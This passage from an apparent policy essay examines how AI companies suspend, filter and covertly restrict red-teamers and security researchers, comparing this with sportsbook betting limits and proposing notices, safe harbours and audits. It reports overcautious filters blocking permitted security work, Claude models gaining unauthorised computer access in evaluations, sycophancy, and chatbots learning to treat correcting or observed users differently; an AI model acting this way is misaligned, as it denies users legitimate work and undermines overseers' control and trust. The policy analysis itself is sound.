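The legal protection mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as flaws that give access to other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. The seventh company, Cohere, allowed adversarial tests if testers immediately reported any harmful output.

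Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or what led to them. They also said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Longpre and colleagues describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. His tests suggested that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Its terms also threatened to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Longpre and colleagues think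 this deters research on copyright, although the wording is aimed at infringement.

AI companies' rules and account suspensions have reportedly led some testers to delay their work until they had seen what happened to others. Some reportedly shared their findings only with close contacts, or disclosed them late. Testers also reportedly had an incentive to choose safer subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never get a reply.

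The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not from a survey. The discussions left out people who had decided against doing such research, so they could understate how many people the rules deterred. However, the authors were arguing for a safe harbour and had reason to emphasise the problem. Their account is good evidence that some researchers experienced these effects, but it can't show how often they occurred.

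### Decisions aimed at particular people

Longpre and colleagues feared that AI companies would follow the example of social media companies. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook said this broke its rules on collecting data and cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a Commission official replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to act against the researchers. People at Facebook made this decision knowing whose accounts they were disabling.

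OpenAI's warnings about its o1 model are harder to classify. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that users who tried to find out more had received emails threatening to cut off their access. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) for generative AI. He complained that the warning hindered his safety testing. OpenAI had given competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning. The rule therefore applied to everyone in order to protect a trade secret, but testers were among the people most likely to break it.

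### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits users from jailbreaking its models without prior authorisation. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. The mention of a warning is new, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The policy states that a blocked request is not in itself a violation.

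Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A programmer may use Claude to look for weaknesses in her own website, but not try to make Claude produce harmful answers. Users also may not create several accounts to submit similar prompts that break the rules. This makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a model responds differently to the same harmful request depending on who seems to be asking.

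Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers by email or with the thumbs-down button, so an accountant who catches an ordinary mistake about tax needs no permission to report it. The restrictions mainly affect red-teamers, whose work involves deliberately asking for things the company forbids.

### Filters that stop security work

In 2026, the most common complaints came from security professionals, who often have to think like attackers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options of a standard developer program. He received an error message saying that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that other researchers lost whole sessions in April. Once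 the filter had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researchers had to start again.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes how a developer asked Claude Code in November to find easy security improvements in his own product. It found one, which took a single line to fix, before the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, according to *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026). Anthropic's help page allows anyone to use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. If the developer's account is accurate, the safeguards blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow.

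Security companies have made similar complaints. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's Talos security group, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to attacks as they happen. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) reported that some researchers were leaving American models for open ones, including Chinese models. Neither source gives the number of people who have left.

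Most of these people were using Claude to find errors in other software, so losing them hurts Anthropic less directly than losing testers of Claude itself. But someone who analyses security flaws for a living is also well placed to notice when a model misjudges one, and a user who has moved to GLM will no longer report Claude's mistakes.

### Answers that Anthropic secretly weakened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that looked for requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the systems that train them. If the classifier detected one, Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user, who, unlike a blocked user, might not know that anything had happened. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original description, which mentions changing the user's prompt and using "steering vectors",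 which adjust the model's internal activity.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The average user would rarely have encountered them, but a researcher who studies how models are built might have done so every day. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect pointed out that the limits could also have hindered firms that test models independently. Such a firm could have published a low score for Fable without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it on purpose.

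In this case, people built a classifier to exclude users by giving them worse service, whereas the currency broker's secret sorting of trades did not make the service worse.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rivals that might lack adequate safeguards. Critics suspected a commercial motive, and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Requests that trigger it now go to an older model, and users of the app see which model answered.

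### Verification programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer security professionals a way around the filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Independent researchers apply as individuals and can get only Defense access. The Red Team tier is for organisations, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized access. Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access.

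Cornelißen lists target response times of two days for Defense access and up to two weeks for Red Team access. Individuals have to show official photo identification, and members generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their conversations. The techtipsy developer objected to both conditions. Record-keeping is awkward for someone whose conversations describe unfixed security holes in his own product.

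Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. It called the initial block correct and suggested, based on a small number of early applicants, that Anthropic favours people with public work linked to a particular organisation, such as conference talks or a security firm with customers.

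OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, requires individuals to prove their identity and own a physical security key. OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result. The company also says it removed some people's access after correcting a fault in its verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. The system may still block an approved user's request or send it to another model.

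One user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that he had used the company's programming tool for two months after passing verification. In the third month, OpenAI flagged one of his tasks, he couldn't get verified again, and he cancelled his subscription. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply that read like a support agent's said the process allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's newer instructions allow another attempt in some cases.

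Neither programme gives members general permission to test the company's own models. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to verified members, so they need separate authorisation to jailbreak Claude.

### The case for blocking testers

A tester and an attacker can send the same prompt, so a filter that checks only the text has to block both or neither. If a company made an exception for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim this too.

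The danger is also more serious than it was when Longpre and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three generalists and three specialists, each worked with an expert in language models, using Mythos 5. Two of the generalists' teams did better than all three specialists' teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the same abilities could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to Tom's Guide, the company also says it has blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapons research.

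Blocking can be justified even if nearly everyone it stops is innocent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people send prompts that look like the start of an attack, and that 990 of them are defenders and ten are attackers. If each attacker would do $10,000 of damage and each blocked defender loses $50 of working time, blocking all 1,000 prevents $100,000 of damage and costs the defenders $49,500.

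The strongest objection is that attackers can use other models, and Cornelißen cites the FBI as saying that they prefer ones without such safeguards. If slightly more than half the attackers in the example switched to one of those and did the same damage, blocking would do more harm than it prevented. The objection matters less the further the unfiltered models lag behind. It is fairly persuasive for simple hacking, which many models can help with, but weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have.

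Testing can itself cause damage. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during evaluations because an outside evaluator's system mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic later resumed external cybersecurity tests with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A company therefore has good reason to be careful about which outsiders test a model with its safeguards off.

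### Suppression or side effect

The security cases look like side effects of a filter. The software blocked people during ordinary work, usually before they had criticised anyone, and the error message Helton received included instructions for requesting an exemption. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had prioritised coverage over precision in Fable's classifiers so that it could launch sooner. It accepted that more users would be wrongly blocked, but nothing suggests that it wanted to block critics.

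Southen's case is more suspicious because Midjourney suspended his accounts after he found embarrassing things about the company. But to find them, he had to generate images that resembled other people's work, so Midjourney could have been enforcing a rule against infringement. It gave no reason, so the published evidence isn't enough to determine why it suspended him.

A company may also do little about a filter that stops testers, even if it doesn't want to silence anyone. Blocking a defender mostly hurts the defender, while a successful attack would damage the company's reputation. When prominent researchers protested the secret restriction on Fable, Anthropic changed it within about a day. Security professionals were still complaining of wrongful blocks seven months after Helton's, though making a classifier more precise is also much harder than adding a notice.

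An investigator could check whether a company suspends testers for publishing criticism by comparing those who published it with others who sent similar prompts but published nothing. Suppose each group had 100 testers. If a filter on prompts caused all the suspensions, the company should have suspended about the same number from each group, perhaps ten. If it suspended 30 of the critics and ten of the others, publication probably mattered. The suspension dates would also help, since a filter would normally act soon after the prompt, while retaliation would follow publication. The investigator would also need to know whether a person or a program made each decision, what reason was recorded, and how often the company reversed such decisions.

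Only the companies have most of these records. An outsider could try sending identical prompts from a known critic's account and an unknown person's, but the experiment would violate the companies' rules if the prompts did.

Even a company that doesn't want to suppress criticism could struggle to measure how many testers its filter wrongly blocks. When it blocks a request, it never learns what the user would have done with the answer, which is the selective labels problem again. It could count how many blocked users later pass verification, but attackers are less likely to apply, and some honest users will refuse to send a passport. Independent reviewers would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of blocked requests, although they would still have to guess at some users' intentions.

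### How companies choose invited testers

Companies also invite outsiders to test their models. Anthropic says it has worked with AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, among others. Invited testers can use models that the public can't. According to Anthropic's system card, external evaluators test different versions of a model, including versions that haven't been trained to avoid harm. Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI, both government institutes, with having "materially improved the security of our systems".

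When the public asks Fable 5 a question that its security filter catches, an older and weaker model answers. Members of the public who tested Fable's hacking skills at its release would therefore mostly have been testing Claude Opus 4.8. Only partners Anthropic had chosen could check its claims about the full model's abilities. The verification programme has since widened this group by letting approved individuals use a later version of Mythos for defensive work.

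The choice of testers affects which errors are found. Companies and governments worry most about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they invite specialists in those subjects. Midjourney had little reason to invite an artist to look for evidence of plagiarism. Longpre and colleagues add that a company can favour testers who share its values, and that a tester who hopes for another invitation has a conflict of interest. Formal requirements also exclude some testers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and an anonymous researcher can't pass an identity check, however good their record of finding flaws.

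Invited testers may still find more serious faults than the public does, since they get better access and more time. But they are probably similar to one another, so their reports may overlap. A pharmacist the company has never heard of might notice, while doing her job, a wrong dose that the approved testers missed.

### Models that the public never uses

Outsiders can't find a model's errors even by accident if a company keeps the model to itself. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

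Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it directly and the public from receiving its wrong answers about drugs. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees may use it to write software or train its successors, so its errors can still reach the public through other products. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the company's tests or look for problems it hadn't considered. They would know only what they learned from the company, its invited testers or leaks.

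The company's own staff could still report errors, and many are highly skilled. But they share an employer, have similar training, and are far fewer than the users of a public chatbot. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update only after the public had started using the model.

Withholding a model from everyone is more like the closed market in Glosten and Milgrom's theory than like a bookmaker's limit. The company stops learning from skilled users even though it isn't singling them out.

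## Measures that keep skilled users able to test and report

Companies hold most of the records that would show which users they exclude and why, so the mildest remedy is to require them to tell those users. Regulators can also guarantee these users some service or protect them while they test the system. If a system scores better when these users are absent, only changing how the company scores it will change that.

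### Telling customers about limits

Since 1 June 2026, sportsbooks in Massachusetts have had to tell customers when they limit their betting. The state's regulator considered requiring only a notice, according to Dorson (2025) in *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited*, but it chose a stronger rule. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Revised Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) contains the text, which requires "a specific explanation" and the names of the markets affected. The text says only that the notice must be "timely", but Edelstein reported that commissioners settled on 48 hours when they approved the rule. They also agreed that a company must send a new notice each time it cuts a limit further, explain limits it set before the rule existed, and keep every notice for the regulator's staff to audit.

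The rule leaves companies free to limit anyone they like. It helps customers mainly by letting them dispute mistakes, such as being wrongly linked to a group of bettors who work together. It also makes companies review old limits, which one commissioner gave as a reason for applying the rule to them. This could matter a good deal, since most stake factors in the state had stayed the same for six months even when customers' betting changed.

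The first letters were vague. DraftKings told one bettor that it had observed "activity indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. Letters to two DraftKings customers mistakenly repeated "indicative of" in the same place, which Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, took as a sign that the company was using a template. Fanatics was slightly more specific, mentioning arbitrage. Customers learned what kind of behaviour each company objected to, but not which of their bets had prompted the objection.

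Even so, the DraftKings letter is evidence of the company's motives. Targeting a market inefficiency means betting on wrong odds, which is what a skilled bettor does. Operators had told the regulator that they limited bettors mostly for violations, not for winning, according to *Take It To The Limit* in the gambling industry newsletter Straight to the Point. Several bettors who posted their letters denied the behaviour described in them. Without the betting records, an outsider can't tell who was right.

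Some bettors said that companies had closed their accounts instead of limiting them. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that the rule did not address closures, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. Parameter reported that the commission would not reconsider the rule at its next three meetings. No figures show how many accounts companies closed, or whether they did so to avoid writing a letter. But the rule gives them a reason to close accounts, because it makes a $10 limit more trouble than a closure. A rule that covered every reduction in service, including closure, would remove that reason.

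At least one company may already have broken the rule. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) reports a staff memo alleging that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers whom it limited between 29 July and 7 September. The regulator had not announced a penalty when it discussed the case in November.

An AI company could send similar notices when it suspends an account, lowers a usage limit or switches someone to a weaker model. The notice can tell the user what the restriction covers and how to appeal without describing what triggered it. Knowing the trigger can help people evade it. A courtsider who learns that a bookmaker flagged him for always betting two seconds after a goal can wait longer, and an attacker who learns which words triggered a filter can rephrase his request. Even a notice that left out the trigger would have warned researchers that Anthropic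 was weakening Claude Fable 5's answers.

Notices do not help against learned exclusion. If a chatbot has gradually become curt with people who correct it, nobody at the company decided that it should, so there is no decision to send a notice about.

### Guaranteeing a minimum service

Australian racing authorities require bookmakers to accept bets up to a set size. Racing NSW, which governs thoroughbred racing in New South Wales, introduced such a rule in 2014, and Racing Victoria followed in 2016. Broadly, a bookmaker covered by Victoria's rule must accept a bet that could cost it up to $2,000 on a city race or $1,000 on a country race. On a city race, a customer can stake $200 on a 10-1 outsider, or about $2,200 at decimal odds of 1.91. The authorities can enforce this because bookmakers need their approval to take bets on the races.

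Setting the minimum by liability addresses the bookmakers' argument about managing liabilities, because a company knows the most it can lose on each bet. The company still has to accept losses to skilled customers. In the earlier example, a skilled bettor gained 5.05 cents per dollar at odds of 1.91, so he would gain about $111 on average from a $2,200 bet. If he found 200 such bets a year, he would cost the bookmaker about $22,000, minus the value of whatever it learned from him.

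The guarantee applies only on the day of the race. By then the odds have usually become more accurate, so it protects a bettor least when his information would be most valuable to the bookmaker. A bookmaker can also reduce its losses by offering everyone worse odds, as Gouker predicted in Massachusetts. His prediction could be tested in Australia, because New South Wales had such a rule for about two years before Victoria did. If the rule made odds worse, bookmakers' margins should have risen on races in New South Wales relative to those in Victoria, and the difference should have narrowed after Victoria adopted its rule in 2016.

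France and Spain reportedly go further and ban stake limits on individual customers. The French ban may rest on consumer law, which forbids a business to refuse a sale to a consumer without a legitimate reason. SBC News says consumer agencies oversee the bans, but it doesn't name the laws, describe their exceptions or report any effect on odds, so it is weak evidence that such bans work. Any ban would also have to cover refusals that don't look like limits. In Britain, bookmakers had set a stake factor of exactly zero on 0.83 per cent of active accounts, which has the same effect as closing them.

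A guaranteed bet is worth little if the bookmaker can cancel it after losing. Dorson described a case in which a DraftKings employee wrongly marked a baseball player as not taking part, and the company's software let a customer combine closely related bets at inflated odds. The customer staked $12,950 and won $934,148. DraftKings asked to cancel the related bets, which would have left him with about $96,000, including returned stakes. Massachusetts refused, partly because commissioners thought the company should have caught the error itself. New Jersey also refused, but Pennsylvania agreed. Making a company pay for its mistakes gives it more reason to prevent them, but also more reason to get rid of customers who look for them. Refusing cancellations therefore works best alongside a guarantee of service.

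An AI company's equivalent would be a promise to give every paying user the advertised model for a minimum number of questions a day, unless the company can show that the user broke a rule. This would be cheaper to keep than the bookmaker's guarantee, because the company doesn't lose money each time a user finds an error. It would protect the accountant who keeps correcting the chatbot on tax, but it would do little for a red-teamer, since the rules forbid much of what she does.

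### Legal and technical safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people who test in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds, one covering legal action and one covering account access, because a company that promises not to sue a tester can still close her account.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers under American laws on computer fraud and on bypassing copyright protections, and waives the terms of use that would forbid their tests. Researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of whether researchers acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil claims, so a researcher who produced illegal images during a test could still face prosecution.

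Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the same rules. It also promises not to limit research because the findings might be against its interests. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to decide who qualifies:

| | Review before testing | Review after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A university, public body or nonprofit | The company, ideally with independent reviewers |
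| What the tester receives | An access key traceable to that organisation | Reasons, an appeal and reinstatement if she acted in good faith |
| How it can fail | The company picks few partners, or leaves out critical ones | The appeal takes so long that the research is out of date |

Review before testing has a precedent at Meta, which gave outside researchers access to social media data with the University of Michigan as intermediary. It divides the work among organisations, each of which vets its own researchers and is responsible for any misuse of its keys. But someone like Reid Southen, an artist with no university affiliation, might find a nonprofit no easier to convince than Midjourney. Review after suspension would suit him better, since it is based on what a tester did, regardless of who she is.

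HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers whom others sue, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to protect responsible AI testing* (2026). None of these commitments directly prevents a suspension, so the measure is closer to the legal safe harbour than the technical one. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A shop that builds its customer service on Claude could authorise tests of its own chatbot, but not of Claude itself.

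It is unclear which companies have adopted the framework. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named any. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions. At the time, OpenAI chose the members of its own network of testers and commissioned their work, which for some came to as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic told researchers in its disclosure policy to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw existed, and to agree with the company on when to publish it. That limit suits security holes better than statistical faults, because one successful attempt can prove a security hole, while showing that a model gives worse answers to some users takes hundreds of questions.

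### Attackers who claim protection

Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbours would protect people based on their conduct, so attackers could not qualify just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who sold a flaw instead of reporting it would break the conditions and lose the protection when anyone investigated.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a thief gains very little from a company's promise not to sue honest researchers. It is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because an attacker who obtains working instructions before his suspension already has what he wanted and may not mind losing his account. For the most dangerous subjects, then, only review before testing gives real protection. Traceable keys make it easier to find out whose vetting failed.

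How accurate the vetting must be depends on how much damage an attacker could do. In the earlier example of a security filter, blocking cost each defender $50 and stopped each attacker from doing $10,000 of damage. If universities approve 600 of the 990 defenders, this saves $30,000, which is worthwhile if they mistakenly approve fewer than three attackers. If each attacker could do $10 million of damage, a single mistake would cost hundreds of times the savings. A company could therefore reasonably offer broad protection for tests of bias, flattery or plagiarism, and very little for tests involving biological weapons.

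Excluding testers creates its own security risk. Longpre and colleagues point out that rules deter honest people more than malicious ones, so attackers may keep exploring weaknesses that researchers have stopped investigating.

### Evaluators and auditors

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, includes a form of safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

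As written, this is stronger than what Longpre and colleagues found at any of the seven companies in 2024, but the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Its provisions on evaluators concern "systemic" risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, so the code offers nothing to a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose at work. Each company also sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators.

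A company could also hire outside auditors, who could use its records to find out how many people it suspended, who or what made each decision, and how many decisions it reversed. Testers can't learn any of this by questioning a model. However, the company usually chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to keep the contract may be reluctant to conclude that the company has been getting rid of its critics. Longpre and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest among financial auditors, who have the same problem. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditor itself and charging the company.

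### Exempting a random share of users

A company can find out what it loses through its restrictions by exempting some users at random. Lenders use the same idea when they lend to a random sample of people they would normally reject.

A bookmaker could exempt a random 5 per cent of customers from its limits at little cost. If the limits would otherwise turn away $1 million of bets a year from skilled customers, who gain about 5 cents per dollar, the exemption would cost about $2,500 a year. The bookmaker would see how the customers it would have limited actually perform, including those it had misjudged. Regulators in Britain and Massachusetts could use the results to work out how many ordinary bettors are limited by mistake, which they have been unable to do.

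An AI company has to exempt whole accounts, not single conversations, because a user who leaves does so after many conversations. It could serve the exempt accounts a version of the model not trained on live ratings, since a learned habit can't be switched off like a rule. It could then compare what share of skilled users remains in each group. With a million users, of whom 2 per cent are skilled, a 5 per cent exemption would include about 1,000 skilled users. If 90 per cent of them were still active after three months, compared with 80 per cent of skilled users elsewhere, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

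In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000 users, the exempt group would include only one skilled user, so a small company would have to exempt a much larger share of its users. No company could safely exempt random strangers from filters on weapons or cyberattacks. A company can exempt users from usage limits, weakened answers and learned behaviour, but it can't use the exemption to measure how many honest testers the most important filters turn away.

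### Scoring a fixed panel

A company can remove the incentive for learned exclusion by recruiting a panel that includes skilled users and paying its members to keep testing each version, even if they would otherwise have left. Because each user's share of the panel's score, wᵢ, is fixed in advance, the change in the score is Σ wᵢΔeᵢ. The second sum in the earlier formula, which rewarded the chatbot for losing users, disappears.

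In the earlier example, a version that drove away the 20 skilled users had a better live score than one that corrected a quarter of everyone's errors. On a panel with the original mix of users, the first version would score 1.78 per cent and the second 1.34 per cent. Since a lower score is better, the company would keep the second.

However, a panel that mirrors the user base gives skilled users very little weight. Suppose they account for 2 per cent of the panel's sessions, and a new version cuts the share of their sessions in which they find errors from 40 to 20 per cent, while the rate for ordinary users rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The overall rate rises from 1.78 to 1.87 per cent, even though the new version may have corrected serious mistakes that ordinary users never notice. The company should therefore also look at the skilled users' results separately.

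A model could also learn to recognise the panel and answer its members more carefully, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with users who would have objected to harmful advice. The company can check for this by sending the panel's questions again from accounts that look ordinary. It should also replace some members regularly, or its staff will keep correcting the kinds of error that the same people tend to look for.

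### Who controls access, and who gets paid

A manager whose bonus depends on a chatbot's error rate should not decide whether to suspend the people who report errors. Giving the decision to a separate access team removes that temptation, but the company needs to hold the team accountable both for the attackers it admits and for the testers it blocks. If the company blames the team only for admitting attackers, the team will block anyone who looks doubtful. A separate team also doesn't prevent learned exclusion, which happens without any decision by that team.

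Paying for reported flaws gives skilled users a reason to report them rather than exploit them or keep quiet. The DraftKings customer could have pointed out the error, as sharp bettors once did with misprints, but he would have earned nothing by reporting it, and he won almost a million dollars by betting on it. Few bookmakers would pay enough to compete with that. This is easier for an AI company, because the accountant who notices a wrong answer can't usually profit from keeping quiet and may need only a modest reward for her time.

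The reward can't exceed the report's value to the company minus the cost of checking. In an earlier example, a tester's report was worth $2,000 because it spared other users an error. If only one report in 20 is valid and each takes $50 to check, the company spends $1,000 on checking for every valid report, so it can pay up to $1,000 for it. If only one in 40 is valid, checking uses up the full $2,000 and leaves nothing for a reward. Companies can reduce worthless reports by accepting them only from people with a good record, but this shuts out a newcomer who has found one serious flaw. A company that decides for itself which reports deserve payment can also declare inconvenient ones out of scope.

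### An audit of skill and service

Massachusetts compared each customer's closing line value with their stake factor. An auditor could similarly compare users' skill with the service they receive from an AI company, but would need new measures of both.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of closing line value is how often a user disputes an answer that the company later corrects. This is easy to calculate, but it omits errors the company never corrected, including any it ignored because it had stopped listening to that user. It would be better to have independent experts judge a sample of disputed answers without knowing who disputed them. To include people who notice errors but don't report them, the auditor could also invite a random sample of users to mark 20 prepared answers, five of them wrong, and subtract each user's false alarms from the errors they catch. The auditor should measure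 skill before the period in which it measures service, because a restricted user has fewer chances to find errors.

There is no single number, like a stake factor, that shows how well a company serves a user. The auditor would need to know how often the company blocked each user's requests, lowered their usage limits, sent them to a weaker model or suspended them. To detect worse answers, the auditor could ask the model the same questions with and without each user's stored history, and have graders compare the answers without knowing which was which. The auditor would also record who stopped using the service.

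The auditor then has to allow for misuse, since skilled users may send more alarming prompts. Independent reviewers should rate a random sample of prompts with the users' names removed. The company's own risk scores are unsuitable because, if its classifier treats expertise as a sign of danger, two users with the same score may have sent very different prompts, and comparing them would hide the classifier's bias against skilled users. The table shows invented results for the share of users a company restricted.

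| Prompts sent | Skilled users restricted | Other users restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 40 of 400 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Not risky | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 245 of 49,000 (0.5%) |
| All | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) | 345 of 50,000 (0.7%) |

Skilled users in this example are about six times as likely to face restrictions, but only because more of them send risky prompts. The company is treating similar prompts alike. If it had restricted 18 of the 600 skilled users whose prompts were harmless, instead of three, it would need to explain the difference. Even when treatment is equal, a company whose filter stops 40 skilled testers loses their reports, whatever the filter's purpose.

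Unlike the regulator in Massachusetts, an AI auditor should collect full data on unrestricted users and on those who left. Repeating the audit after six months, as Massachusetts did, would show whether the company lifts its restrictions. A regulator could publish the totals without naming any user or revealing how the filters work.

This kind of audit can reveal unequal treatment by people or by a classifier. To attribute unequal treatment to training, the auditor would have to compare the model before and after the company trained it on users' ratings, or use an exempt group like the one described above.

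### Penalties for both kinds of mistake

Once an audit can identify wrongful exclusions, a regulator can penalise them. Regulators more often penalise firms for accepting people they should have excluded. A bank may have to pay a penalty for serving a criminal, but seldom for turning away an honest customer. Obidzinski and Verdier (2026), in *Regulation of Selection Technologies*, model a monopoly in this position that chooses its price and the quality of its screening. Anyone it excludes has to use a worse service from its competitors, much as a blocked Claude user may turn to a weaker open model.

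A simpler calculation, with a fixed price and fixed screening, shows why one-sided penalties lead to too much exclusion. Let p be the chance that a user is an attacker, D what the company loses by serving one, and V what it loses by excluding an honest user. The company excludes her when

p × D > (1 − p) × V,

which means whenever p is above V/(V + D). If D is $10,000 and V is $50, it excludes anyone with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being an attacker. Doubling D through a fine for serving attackers lowers the cutoff to 0.25 per cent. But suppose that excluding an honest user costs society $500, because other people lose the benefit of her reports. The cutoff ought then to be about 4.8 per cent. A penalty of $450 for each wrongful exclusion would bring the company to that point. If the regulator could prove only one case in ten, it would have to charge $4,500.

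In Obidzinski and Verdier's model, the company can also respond by changing its price or its screening. When raising the price and improving screening are alternative ways to increase profit, a larger penalty for admitting the wrong customers leads the company to raise the price and screen less accurately. It then loses honest customers as well as the others. An AI company under similar pressure might offer its best model only to large corporations instead of building a more precise filter, which would exclude an independent tester without assessing her. Obidzinski and Verdier find that penalties for admitting the wrong people can leave honest customers worse off, and that a regulator needs at least two instruments to get the right people served. They compare several that could accompany these penalties, including a price cap and a penalty for wrongful exclusion.

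In their model, customers also decide whether to follow the rules, based partly on whether doing so gets them served. Suppose a filter excludes 90 per cent of people who break the rules and 10 per cent of those who keep them. Keeping the rules then raises a person's chance of service from 10 to 90 per cent, a gain of 80 percentage points. If the company tightens the filter until it excludes 99 and 60 per cent, keeping the rules raises the chance only from 1 to 40 per cent, a gain of 39 points. A tester who expects a suspension either way has less reason to register, stay within the agreed limits or report to the company before she publishes.
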